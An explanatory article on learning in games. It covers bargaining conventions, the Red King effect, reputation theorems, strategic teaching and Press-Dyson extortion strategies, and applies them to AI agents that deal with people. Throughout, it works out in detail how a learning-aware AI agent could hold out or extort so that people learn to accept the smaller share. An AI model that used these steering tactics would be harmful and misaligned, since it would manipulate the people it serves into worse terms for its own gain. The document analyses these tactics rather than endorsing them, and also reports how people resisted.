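# How fast AI agents that model human learning can steer people toward conventions that favor the AI

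## Conventions, learning speed and why the slower side often wins

In game theory, a convention is a stable pattern of play that each side follows because it expects the other to do the same. Driving on the right is an easy convention to settle on, since people don't much mind which side they use as long as everyone picks the same one. Other conventions divide a gain, and the two sides prefer different divisions. Examples include flatmates' customs about who cleans and traders' customs about how much of a discount a regular customer can expect. Most of these customs developed without a formal agreement, as people tried things, saw what they got, and adjusted until neither side had a reason to change.

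AI agents that buy, sell, schedule or negotiate with people also form conventions with them, and they can adjust much faster than a person. Research on learning in games, much of it by biologists and philosophers, gives some reason to doubt that this speed helps them. When two sides learn to deal with each other, the faster side often accommodates the slower one and ends up with worse terms. Whether this happens to an AI agent depends on whether it models how people learn and plans around their learning.

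### The demand game

A small bargaining game, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, shows the problem. Two players have 10 units to divide. Each demands 4, 5 or 6 without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what it demanded; otherwise, both get nothing. In each cell of the table, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

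| | Other demands 4 | Other demands 5 | Other demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **Demand 5** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Demand 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is the action that gives it the most, given what the other player does. Against a demand of 4 the best response is 6, against 5 it is 5, and against 6 it is 4, because 4 units are better than none.

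The game has three conventions, 4-6, 5-5 and 6-4, in which each player's demand is a best response to the other's. At 4-6, the player with the smaller share would prefer a different arrangement but can't get one by acting alone, since raising its demand to 5 or 6 while the other player still demands 6 leaves it with nothing. There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomize, but the usual models of learning don't settle there. Which of the three conventions two sensible players will reach depends on how they learn, because the payoffs alone don't determine it.

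### Learners, regret and commitment

Here, a learner is a player that adjusts its actions to past results without planning around the other side's learning. It may copy whatever has worked for its neighbors, or remember the last few demands it faced and choose the best response to them. Either way, it acts roughly as if its choices didn't affect the other player's later behavior.

Computer scientists often judge a learner by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in hindsight. Suppose that over ten rounds the other side demands 6 seven times and 4 three times, and the learner demands 5 throughout. The learner collects 15 units, with 5 in each of three rounds and nothing in the other seven. Demanding 6 every time would have earned 18, and demanding 4 every time would have earned 40. Its regret is 25, or 2.5 per round. A no-regret learner is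 one whose average regret shrinks to zero over time, whatever the other side does.

Suppose one player, the leader, openly commits to a strategy before the other, the follower, chooses. The leader may commit to a single action or to a fixed random mixture of actions, and the follower then plays its best response. The most the leader can earn per round this way is called its Stackelberg value, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. In the demand game, a leader that commits to demanding 4, 5 or 6 earns that amount, because the follower's best response is to demand 6, 5 or 4 respectively. No mixture can earn the leader more than 6, because that is the highest payoff in the table. The Stackelberg value is therefore 6, which leaves the follower with 4.

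The leader doesn't need to announce anything to a no-regret learner. If the leader demands 6 every round, each round in which the learner demands 5 or 6 adds 4 units to the learner's regret. A learner whose average regret goes to zero can make such demands in only a vanishing share of rounds, so the leader's average income rises toward 6. The leader earns nothing while it waits, and how long it can keep waiting matters a good deal in the theory of reputation.

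### The Red King effect

One side in that example was stubborn rather than slow. The link between stubbornness and slowness came from biology, where faster evolution was generally thought to be an advantage. Under the Red Queen effect, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place, a parasite that evolves faster than its host keeps the upper hand. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, asked whether the same holds for mutualisms, partnerships between species from which both gain, such as ants that guard caterpillars in exchange for food. They found that the slowly evolving species is likely to take a disproportionate share of the benefits.

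Their model gives each species two ways to behave, generous or selfish. The partnership works best when one species is generous and the other selfish, and each would rather be the selfish one. The Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) describes two starting points. If most encounters pair selfish with selfish, both species do badly, and either would gain by turning generous. The faster species turns first, after which the slower one has no reason to change and keeps the larger share. If most encounters pair generous with generous, the faster species turns selfish first and gets the larger share. The faster species moves first in both cases, which hurts it only when that move is a concession.

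Bergstrom and Lachmann had another reason to expect the first kind of start. Each species grows best in places where it is the selfish partner, so most migrants into a new area probably come from such places and bring selfish habits with them.

The demand game has a similar bias. Suppose a third of each population, one quick to adapt and one slow, demands 4, a third demands 5 and a third demands 6. A demand of 4 then always succeeds and earns 4. A demand of 5 succeeds two times in three and earns 3.3 on average, while a demand of 6 averages only 2. Both populations therefore start to drift toward 4, and the quick one gets there first.

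The slow population, still mostly undecided, now faces opponents who increasingly demand 4. Once more than two-thirds of them do so, and few enough demand 5, demanding 6 yields more than demanding 4 or 5, and the slow population begins to raise its demands. Members of the quick population who experiment with 5 or 6 then increasingly get nothing, which keeps them at 4. The two sides have arrived at a 4-6 convention that nobody planned. They can also end up at the equal split, because demanding 5 beats demanding 4 a little earlier, as soon as fewer than a fifth of the quick population still demand 6. If the slow population turns to 5 at that point, it can bring the quick population to 5 as well.

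*The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor, 2017) compares the mechanism to an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two drivers race toward each other, and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can still swerve. A slow-learning population has a similar advantage, but whereas Schelling's driver commits to going straight, the population is stuck with whatever it happened to be doing at the start. It benefits because its members start out making a mix of demands, and the other side's safe reply to that mix is a low demand.

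### From species to social groups

Human groups have no fixed rates of evolution, but they can still differ in how fast they learn about each other. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, pointed out that a difference in group size alone can cause this. When people meet at random, members of a small group often meet members of a large one, while members of the large group seldom meet anyone from the small one. How well the minority does therefore depends heavily on how it handles the majority, so it adapts to the majority faster than the majority adapts to it.

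Bruner simulated two groups playing the 4-5-6 game under the replicator dynamic, a standard rule by which strategies spread if they earn more than the group's average and decline if they earn less. Players could treat the two groups differently. When the groups were the same size, nearly 60% of runs ended in an equal split between them, and the remaining runs favored each group equally often. When the minority made up 1% of the population, about 62% of runs ended with its members demanding only 4 from the majority, and fewer than 7% ended with them demanding 6. The two groups had the same preferences and abilities, and neither was prejudiced against the other.

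As a check, Bruner replaced the replicator dynamic with a rule under which the same fraction of each group switches to its best response in every period. The groups still differed in size but no longer in speed, and the disadvantage disappeared. So, at least in the model, the difference in response rates causes the disadvantage.

O'Connor recovered the effect in a different kind of model, where each simulated person remembered the last few demands from the other group and played the best response to them. Minority members meet the majority more often than majority members meet the minority, so their memories updated faster, and they again tended to end up with the low demand. She also varied speed directly in the 4-5-6 game by letting one population evolve up to ten times as fast as the other. The slower population was again more likely to end up demanding 6.

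The faster-learning group did worse when people were more likely to open with the high demand on first meeting a stranger from the other group. O'Connor varied that chance in one version with demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a majority of 90%. As it rose, the share of runs in which the slower-learning majority ended up demanding 7 went from 20% to about 85%, because the group that reacts faster to aggressive openings is the first to learn to give in. The effect can reverse in some games. When O'Connor lowered the smallest demand to 1 or 2, cautious demands yielded so little that fast learners did better by starting high, and the faster group benefited.

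"Speed" means several things in this literature, and the differences matter for machines. O'Connor discusses a 1993 model by the economist H. Peyton Young in which the two sides differ only in how much past play they can consult. The side with the shorter memory gets the worse deal, because a few unusual demands are enough to change its mind. By that measure, a computer that keeps a long record and weighs all of it equally is a slow player, however fast it calculates. Stakes also matter. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models how norms for ordering authors arise. In the model, senior researchers who contribute more also lose more when a collaboration fails, which puts them under more pressure to adapt, and the resulting norm can favor junior researchers.

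*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to separate some of these factors in mutualisms over very long periods. In the model, rare mutations occasionally shift a pair of populations from one convention to another. Which side did better in the long run depended on population size and how strongly each population responded to differences in payoff, but not on generation length. Several of the short-run results disappeared or reversed over this longer period, so an advantage from slowness need not be permanent. How long it would last among people is unknown.

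### A test with people

These results all come from models, and people may not learn the way simulated populations do. In *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019) had 112 people bargain for real money in 14 sessions of eight.

The computer assigned six people in each session to a majority and two to a minority, and in every round it paired each minority member with someone from the majority. Over 100 rounds, a minority member played every time and a majority member about 33 times. No participant knew there were groups. The screen offered a choice between "4" and "6" without mentioning demands. Mohseni and colleagues had removed the option of 5 because laboratory subjects are strongly drawn to equal splits and would probably have chosen 5 right away. Each participant received $7 plus the average payoff from five randomly chosen rounds.

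In the first 20 rounds the two groups behaved almost identically. In the last 20, minority members chose 4 in 69% of their decisions and majority members in 50%, a gap of 19 percentage points (p = 0.04). The gap was in the predicted direction in nine of the 14 sessions and exceeded 25 points in seven of them, while only one session had a gap that large in the opposite direction. The theory predicts roughly this much variation between sessions. When the researchers simulated groups of six and two, the majority came out ahead in only 65% of runs.

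But the study is small. Its statistical power was 0.58, so an experiment of this size would miss a real effect of this magnitude about four times in ten, and Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. Because participants could not choose 5, the experiment also provides little evidence about situations in which an even split is available and everyone can see it. It varied group size, and learning speed followed from the extra practice, so it is indirect evidence about the effect of speed itself.

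Even in sessions where the minority mostly chose 4, some majority members kept choosing 4 themselves and earned less than they could have. They may have disliked taking more than the other person or risking getting nothing, preferences that the simulated populations lacked.

### Reacting quickly and seeing ahead

The Red King effect concerns two sides that both learn blindly, but an AI agent could behave differently, as a result from machine learning helps to show. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studied algorithms that classify people who adapt to the classification, such as spam filters and the spammers who write around them. It showed that which side leads depends on who updates more often, whereas earlier work had assumed that the algorithm leads and the people follow.

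The faster side can update many times between two updates of the slower side, enough to get close to its best response. The slower side's results therefore depend on how the faster side reacts to its next move, rather than on the faster side's current behavior. Suppose a company retrains its spam filter every couple of hours and spammers revise their emails once a week. The spammers' earnings for the week depend on the retrained filter, so they do best by choosing emails that will still get through after the filter has reacted. If the gap in speed is large enough and the slower side learns from its results, play converges to the outcome in which the slower side is the Stackelberg leader.

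Ride-hailing drivers have done this in practice. Zrnic and colleagues cite field research by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who observed drivers logging off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares. The drivers then logged back on. The algorithm was far quicker than the drivers, and they exploited its speed.

Being slower doesn't guarantee the lead, though. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026) describes two learning algorithms in a game where both players want to meet but each prefers a different place. Both algorithms started by choosing at random. The faster one settled on its own favorite while the slower one was still varying its choices, so the slower one ended up as the follower and earned less.

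A fast player can also hold still on purpose. In the model of Zrnic and colleagues, a company that is free to choose how often it updates can steer play to either outcome, the one where it leads or the one where it follows. (Leading isn't always better. In one standard classification problem both sides prefer that the people lead. In the demand game, the leader's 6 beats the follower's 4.)

Suppose a person who reconsiders once a week plays the demand game with an AI agent that can change its demand every second and always plays the best response to the person's current demand. When the person demands 4, the agent demands 6 and the person gets 4. When the person tries 5, the agent moves to 5. When the person tries 6, the agent drops to 4 within a second or two, and the person gets 6. After a few weeks, anyone would settle on 6, and the agent would get only 4 for as long as it kept best-responding.

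If the same agent has a model of how the person learns, it can demand 6 and keep demanding it. The person tries 6 and then 5, gets nothing either time, then tries 4 and gets 4. An agent that plans around the other side's adjustment is called a steering agent. The general property is learning-awareness, which means taking into account how one's own actions change what the other player will learn to do. Both versions of the agent run at the same speed, but the reactive one takes the person's present demand as given, while the learning-aware one works out what the person will demand next month if it keeps demanding 6.

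## One player who foresees how the others will learn (1989–2002)

An AI agent that holds out for 6 gives up income now to earn more than an even split later. Long before AI agents bargained with anyone, economists worked out when this is profitable for firms that want a reputation for toughness and for bargainers who refuse to budge. Their answers depend mostly on what they assumed about the other side.

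### A reputation for holding out

Suppose a chain store has branches in many towns. In one town after another, a competitor who knows what happened in the earlier towns decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor enters, the store can share the market or start a price war, which hurts both of them. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024), an MIT lecture, goes through the textbook reasoning, which runs backward from the last town. There the store has no later competitors to deter, so it shares. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the second-to-last town would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Yet a competitor who had watched a hundred others enter and get a price war would surely hesitate. The economist Reinhard Selten called this the chain store paradox in 1978.

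In 1982 David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts found a solution. If competitors think there is a small chance that the store's owner likes to fight, an ordinary owner has a reason to fight too, because fighting keeps that suspicion alive. In their model, competitors stay out of every town except a fixed number at the end, no matter how many towns there are. But the result depends on what the competitors suspect. A small chance that the owner always shares the market changes nothing, and later work showed that a suitably tailored suspicion could support a very wide range of outcomes.

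Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, removed most of this dependence. In their model one patient player meets a long series of opponents. Each opponent plays once, knows the whole record, and cares only about its own round. The opponents may suspect all sorts of things about the patient player, provided they give some probability, however small, to its being the type that always plays the action it would most like to commit to. If the player is patient enough, its payoff in every equilibrium is then at least close to what open commitment to that action would earn. (The 1989 theorem deals with commitment to a single action. The same two economists extended it to random mixtures in 1992, but in the demand game both versions give 6.)

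The proof limits how often the opponents can fail to choose the best response to what the player actually does. In the demand game, an opponent who expects a demand of 6 with a probability above one third does best to demand 4, whatever else it thinks the player might do. Suppose the opponents start with a 1% suspicion that the player always demands 6, and the player does demand 6 every time. Any opponent who demands 5 or 6 must have given a demand of 6 a probability of at most one third. When the player then demands 6, the suspicion at least triples by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. It can go from 1% to 3%, 9%, 27% and 81%, but it can't triple again, because a probability can't exceed 100%. So at most four opponents can fail to demand 4. If the initial suspicion is one in a million, the limit is 12.

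Whether those rounds are worthwhile for the player depends on its discount factor, the weight it puts on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% suspicion, the player is guaranteed an average of at least 5.7 per round. With a suspicion of one in a million, the guaranteed average is still about 5.3, which is more than an even split. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the guaranteed average is below 4 even with the 1% suspicion.

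As Wolitzky points out, the opponents only have to expect the player to repeat the action, not conclude that it is truly committed. That makes the argument fairly robust, but it can fail for an AI agent already on friendly terms with someone. An agent that has accepted an even split even once can't be the type that always demands 6, so the suspicion that it is drops to zero, and later demands for 6 can't raise it. Later theorists restored the effect by assuming a small chance in every round that the player's type has changed. This assumption may suit software well, because a customer who knows that a company could have replaced its pricing agent overnight has reason to take a sudden run of 6s seriously.

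Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed in 2004 that a player's reputation for doing something it would rather not do disappears in the long run if opponents see its actions only imperfectly. A restaurant known for good food, for example, is tempted to save on ingredients now and then, and these lapses eventually ruin its reputation. An agent that has reached 6-4 in the demand game has no such temptation, because demanding 6 is already the best response to somebody who demands 4.

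### What the wait costs

Few people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose instead that a person keeps a tally of what each demand would have earned against the AI's past demands, and always makes the demand with the highest total. Game theorists call this fictitious play, one of the oldest models of learning.

After the person and the AI have played 5-5 for n rounds, the person's tally is 5n for a demand of 5, 4n for a demand of 4, and 0 for a demand of 6. The AI then starts to demand 6. In each round after that, a demand of 4 would have earned the person 4, and a demand of 5 or 6 would have earned nothing. After m such rounds, the total for 4 is 4n + 4m, while the total for 5 is still 5n. The person switches to 4 once 4n + 4m exceeds 5n, which happens when m exceeds n/4.

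With n = 100, the AI has to hold out for about 25 rounds. It would otherwise have earned 5 units in each, so it forgoes about 125 units. Afterward it earns 6 units per round instead of 5, so it needs about 125 more rounds to recover the loss. It comes out ahead only if the relationship lasts more than 150 rounds from when it starts holding out. The person also loses 125 units while the AI holds out, and then one more in every later round.

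A person who remembers only the last 20 rounds is much easier to steer. After five rounds of facing a demand of 6, the person remembers fifteen demands of 5 and five of 6. Demanding 5 would have earned 75 over those 20 rounds and demanding 4 would have earned 80, so the person switches to 4.

| What the person remembers | Rounds the AI holds out | Units it forgoes | Rounds until it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
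| The last 20 rounds only | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| All of 100 rounds at 5-5 | about 25 | about 125 | about 150 |
| All of 1,000 rounds at 5-5 | about 250 | about 1,250 | about 1,500 |

Steering benefits the AI only if its horizon, the number of rounds over which it counts its payoff, is long compared with the time the person takes to adapt. Faster computing does not shorten that time, because the tally changes only when the two play another round. If they play once a week, 150 rounds take almost three years.

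Unlike in the Red King effect, a person's slowness to learn protects them only by increasing what the AI loses while it waits. If the AI can tolerate that loss, the person still ends up with 4. The age of the custom matters for the same reason. An AI that demands 6 from the first meeting has no history of even splits to overcome, so it loses least by steering someone at the very beginning.

The AI also has less to gain from holding out if the relationship might end early. Suppose there is a fixed chance after every round that the two never meet again, and the AI otherwise values all rounds equally. Waiting 25 rounds is then worthwhile only if that chance is below about 0.7% per round, and waiting five rounds only if it is below about 3.6%. At 1%, the AI should hold out against the forgetful person but not against the one with the long memory.

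*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) notes that Fudenberg and Levine's theorem depends heavily on this point, since the patient player must expect to play a very large number of rounds. The example with a fixed chance of parting probably also favors the AI too much, because somebody who keeps getting nothing has more reason to leave than somebody who gets 5, so holding out can itself shorten the horizon. A person who can get more than 4 elsewhere has no reason to concede.

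### Clever agents and crowds

The AI in these calculations uses its foresight to change what the person will do later. With weaker foresight, it would only predict the person's next move and respond to it. In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) asked how much a player gains from this weaker foresight alone.

They added "clever" agents to Young's model, in which each side plays the best response to the other's recent demands. Clever agents instead predict the other side's best response and play the best response to that.

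Simple and clever AIs respond differently to an accident. Suppose an AI has been splitting evenly with a person who remembers 20 rounds, and a glitch makes it demand 6 five times in a row. A simple AI checks the person's record, which contains only 5s, and goes back to demanding 5. A clever AI checks its own record, predicts that the person is about to demand 4, and stays at 6, so the mistake leads to a convention that favors it. But the clever AI would never have demanded 6 without the glitch, because as long as its own record consists of 5s, it predicts that the person will demand 5 and demands 5 itself.

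Sáez-Martí and Weibull found that clever agents gain an advantage in some cases. But if everyone is equally well informed about past play, the long-run outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, as it is without clever agents. This solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. In the demand game it is the even split, since 5 times 5 is more than 4 times 6.

Young's models explain why the even split tends to last. Rare mistakes can move a population from one convention to another, and over a very long time the convention that takes the most mistakes to upset prevails. To upset 5-5, mistaken demands of 6 must make up more than a fifth of what the other side remembers. A 6-4 convention is easier to upset. If the side that usually demands 4 demands 5 in more than a sixth of remembered rounds, the favored side does better to demand a sure 5 than to risk demanding 6.

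This gives people who learn some hope of undoing a bad convention against others who learn, but none against an agent that stays at 6 whatever they do, because such an agent doesn't respond to their mistakes. The result also concerns the very long run, so we can infer little from it about the first few years of a relationship.

Matros, in *Clever agents in adaptive learning*, later extended the analysis from bargaining to two-player games in general. As long as some of the population isn't clever, the process settles in the same self-contained set of strategies as before, but the mix of strategies within that set can depend on how many clever agents there are. Khan and Peeters (2014), in *Cognitive hierarchies in adaptive play*, allowed deeper chains of reasoning and found that deeper reasoning can hurt both the reasoner and the reasoner's population.

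That might happen in the demand game. Suppose the person has demanded 6 five times by mistake. A clever AI looks at its own past demands of 5, predicts that the person will demand 5, and keeps demanding 5. An AI that reasons one step further assumes the person is clever too, expects the person to count on a concession, and drops to 4. If the person was only looking at the AI's past demands, the AI has given up a unit unnecessarily.

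An agent's influence also depends on how many others its partner deals with. Economists usually justify the assumption that people in a large population ignore their effect on others by saying that each person is too small to matter. In *Learning from Personal-Experience*, Ellison (1997) examined that justification by adding one rational player to a large population that uses fictitious play, with each person learning only from their own encounters.

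The justification looks sound in a settled crowd. If 101 players meet at random, and 100 of them have long demanded 5 while one decides to demand 6, each of the 100 meets the holdout in about 1% of their rounds. They would need to see 6 in more than a fifth of their rounds before a demand of 4 looked better than 5, so they never switch, and the holdout gets nothing for as long as it persists.

In a young population, however, somebody who has met only three people, all of whom demanded 5, will switch to 4 after one encounter with the holdout, because the tally is then 16 to 15 in favor of 4. The people that person meets next will see a 4 instead of a 5, which changes their tallies too. Ellison found that learning from personal experience naturally produces this kind of contagion, and that the contagion sometimes gives the rational player a reason to act against its immediate interest.

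### People as teachers

All of this is theory about an ideal forward-looking player. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong used data from laboratory games to investigate whether people ever plan around other people's learning, a behavior they called strategic teaching.

They started with a model of ordinary learning called experience-weighted attraction. A learner in this model scores every option by what it has earned, what it would have earned when the learner chose something else, and how fast old results fade. The person with the tally is a special case who gives full weight to what unchosen options would have earned and forgets nothing.

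*Sophisticated Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2002) mixes these learners with sophisticated players, who forecast what everyone else will do. Some look only one round ahead, much like the clever agents in the bargaining model. The farsighted ones forecast over many rounds and pick the plan of action with the highest total discounted payoff. They will accept a loss now if it teaches the learners to act in ways that earn the farsighted players more later.

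The data came from two kinds of game. In a beauty contest, everyone picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction, such as two thirds, of the average, so players do better if they can guess how far the others have reasoned. In a repeated trust game, one long-term player, such as a borrower, deals with a series of partners who must decide whether to trust that player without knowing whether the player is honest. A dishonest borrower can gain by repaying for a while and defaulting near the end.

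The mixed model described and predicted people's choices better than the model with ordinary learners alone. In the trust games, the teaching model also predicted choices better than the standard theory of reputation, in which partners revise their suspicions about the borrower's type. Camerer and colleagues had adjusted that theory to allow for noisy choices.

This affects which of the earlier calculations to trust. If partners mostly learn from results, steering them seems to take closer to the 25 rounds of the tally than the four rounds of the reputation theorem. But a better prediction is only indirect evidence of what the players were thinking, because a borrower who repays out of habit and defaults near the end would look much like a teacher.

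The same three economists followed this up with *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (Chong, Camerer and Ho), which allows for long-term players who never look ahead. That seems a sensible precaution, since a player who can teach may not.

### When both sides hold out

If people can teach, a person playing with an AI agent may try to teach it. The reputation theorem is of little use here because it assumes opponents who care only about the present round, and a person who deals with the same agent for years will also think about later rounds.

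Wolitzky notes that patient opponents may suspect the agent will punish them as soon as they give in, and no amount of firmness beforehand can prove otherwise. This worry doesn't apply in the demand game, because an opponent who demands 4 gets 4 whatever the agent does. Klaus Schmidt showed in 1993 that in games of this kind a player who is much more patient than its opponent still gets its way. The result can fail when the two are equally patient, because the rounds the agent is willing to sacrifice may no longer be enough to convince an opponent who is just as willing to wait.

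A war of attrition tends to follow, which Abreu and Gul (2000) analyzed in *Bargaining and Reputation*. In their model, each side is either reasonable or, with a small probability, an obstinate type that never accepts less than a fixed share. Reasonable players pretend to be obstinate, and the first to drop the pretense gets what the other leaves. The model concerns a single sum of money, but the same calculations apply to the demand game if a concession settles the convention permanently.

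Suppose both players insist on 6, each discounts the future by 1% per round, and each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is obstinate. A player who gives in gets 4, so waiting one more round loses it 1% of 4, or 0.04. If the other player gives in during that round, the player who waited gets 6 instead of 4, a gain of 2. The expected gain from waiting equals the loss when the other player has a 2% chance of giving in, and in equilibrium each reasonable player gives in at that rate.

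The standoff then lasts about 25 rounds on average, and it never ends in the rare case that both sides really are obstinate. After discounting, each side can expect an average payoff of 4 per round, the same as if it had given in at the start. The standoff uses up a fifth of what they had to share.

Small differences between the sides change this outcome a great deal. If the AI discounts by only half a percent per round, the person gives in at once with a probability of 90%. The probability is also 90% if the two are equally patient but the person thinks there is a 10% chance, rather than 1%, that the AI is obstinate. In both cases the person's reputation for obstinacy grows too slowly to keep up with the AI's, and an early concession makes up the difference. Abreu and Gul also show that, if each side could be obstinate about many different shares, the delay disappears as the chance of obstinacy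 shrinks toward zero. The sides then divide the money in inverse proportion to their impatience, so a player who is twice as patient gets two thirds.

Demanding less can also strengthen a player's position. Suppose the two sides are again equally patient and equally likely to be obstinate, but the person insists on 5 while the AI insists on 6. The AI now has more to lose from delay, since giving in would bring it 5 rather than 4, and it gives in at once about 60% of the time. The person can expect an average of 4.6, compared with 4 from insisting on 6. The modest demand helps much less against an AI that is twice as patient. The person still gives in at once 82% of the time, down from 90%.

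## Extortion strategies and the people who resisted them (2012–2023)

An AI can steer someone in the demand game by repeating a demand, but repeating one move doesn't work in the prisoner's dilemma, the game researchers have studied most. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher in any single round, whatever the other player does. An AI that always cooperates therefore teaches a learner to exploit it, and one that always defects teaches the learner to defect too, so the Stackelberg value is only 1.

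To earn more, the AI has to make its behavior depend on what its partner did. Tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move, is the best-known such rule, and it gives both players about the same payoff. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed how a simple rule could force a partner into an unequal division, which researchers had generally assumed was impossible.

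### How one player can fix the split

Their extortioner needs to remember only the last round. Its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way that round could have gone. This is one of their examples:

| Last round | Extortioner got | Partner got | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 (50%) |
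| Only the partner cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Press and Dyson worked out the consequences with determinants and named these rules zero-determinant strategies, but counting moves gives the same result. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of rounds with each of the four outcomes, in the order of the table. The extortioner cooperates in a + b of the rounds. According to the table, it cooperates after 11/13 of a, plus half of b, plus 7/26 of c. In a long game these two shares must be equal, because they count the same moves, shifted by one round. Setting them equal and multiplying by 26 gives 4a + 13b = 7c.

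A player's surplus is the amount by which its average score exceeds 1, the score it would get if both players always defected. The extortioner's surplus is 2a − b + 4c and the partner's is 2a + 4b − c. Three times the partner's surplus minus the extortioner's is 4a + 13b − 7c, which is zero, so the extortioner's surplus is three times the partner's. The partner's choices affect how often each outcome occurs, but not this ratio.

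The multiple is called the extortion factor, χ, and equals 3 in the example. For any χ above 1, the four probabilities are 1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4) and 0. Here φ determines how readily the extortioner changes its move. It can be at most 1/(4χ + 1), and is 1/26 in the example.

### A partner who adapts

Suppose the partner cooperates at random in some share of rounds and raises that share whenever doing so improves its own score. Against the extortioner in the example, the long-run averages are:

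| Partner cooperates | Partner's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| In 25% of rounds | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| In 50% of rounds | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| In 75% of rounds | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Each step toward cooperation raises the partner's score, so it keeps going until it always cooperates. Each step also raises the extortioner's score by three times as much, and the extortioner ends up with more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated a more flexible partner, which had four probabilities of its own and adjusted them in small steps. They set the extortion factor to 5 and tried many ways of adapting. The partner reached full cooperation every time, although they didn't prove that it always must. At that point the extortioner gets 3.94 and the partner 1.59. Higher factors leave the partner with barely more than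 1, so it has little reason to cooperate.

Press and Dyson proved that the partner can't escape the fixed ratio by changing its strategy quickly, even on every move, or by remembering more of the past than the extortioner does.

But extortion doesn't work on every learner. The person from the earlier calculations, who tallies what each option would have earned against the AI's past moves, would never cooperate here, because defecting would have earned more in every past round. Both sides would be stuck at 1. Extortion requires a partner who compares the long-run results of whole strategies, and even for that partner the start is discouraging. If both have been defecting and the partner tries cooperating once, it loses 1 unit immediately. The extortioner's later cooperation returns about 2.2 units on average, but 73% of the time it returns nothing.

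A related strategy holds the partner's average score at exactly 2, whatever the partner does, by cooperating with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the same four outcomes. Other probabilities can fix that average anywhere between 1 and 3. Press and Dyson pointed out that a player could switch slowly among such strategies to reward any behavior it likes, such as an arbitrary pattern in the partner's last thousand moves, and so guide how the partner adapts.

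Extortion does badly when extortioners meet each other, because neither ever cooperates after mutual defection. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) reports that in an evolving population these strategies give way to less coercive ones. Extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations, according to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012). AI agents and the people they deal with are separate populations in this sense. The extortioner must also keep its strategy fixed, or at least change it more slowly than its partner does, much as in the Red King effect.

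### Refusing the offer

Press and Dyson saw that the partner could do better if it had a theory of mind. The partner described so far only improves its own score and treats the extortioner as part of the environment. A partner with a theory of mind realizes that the extortioner has a strategy and could change it in response to what the partner does. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other rejects it. The partner can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for a smaller multiple.

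A partner in the example who stops cooperating altogether loses only 0.91 per round, while the extortioner loses 2.73. But refusal works only if the extortioner is paying attention. If she has set her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, resistance achieves nothing. They advise her to go to lunch if the partner has no theory of mind, and otherwise to stay and watch for signs of refusal.

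### People against the programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested this on 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program and earned ten cents a point. The researchers did not tell them how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they had.

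Sixteen students faced a strong extortioner with a factor of 3, which cooperated with probabilities of 69%, 0%, 54% and 0% after the four outcomes. Another 14 faced a milder one with a factor of 1.5. The remaining 30 faced generous programs, which take the larger shortfall themselves. If the scores fall short of 3, the strongly generous program falls short by three times as much as the student. Against all four programs, students would have earned the most by always cooperating.

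Both extortioners outscored the students they played, as the theory predicts, but earned less than the generous programs. The strong extortioner averaged 1.92 points per round and the mild one 2.08, while the mildly generous program averaged 2.35 and the strongly generous one 2.37. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortioners and 68% against the generous programs. Their cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against the extortioners it rose only from 30% to 40%, an increase that could have been due to chance. By the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner had stopped cooperating entirely.

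A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often against the strong extortioner earned about 1.1 cents less per round, while the program earned 2.9 cents less. More than half of the participants said afterward that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

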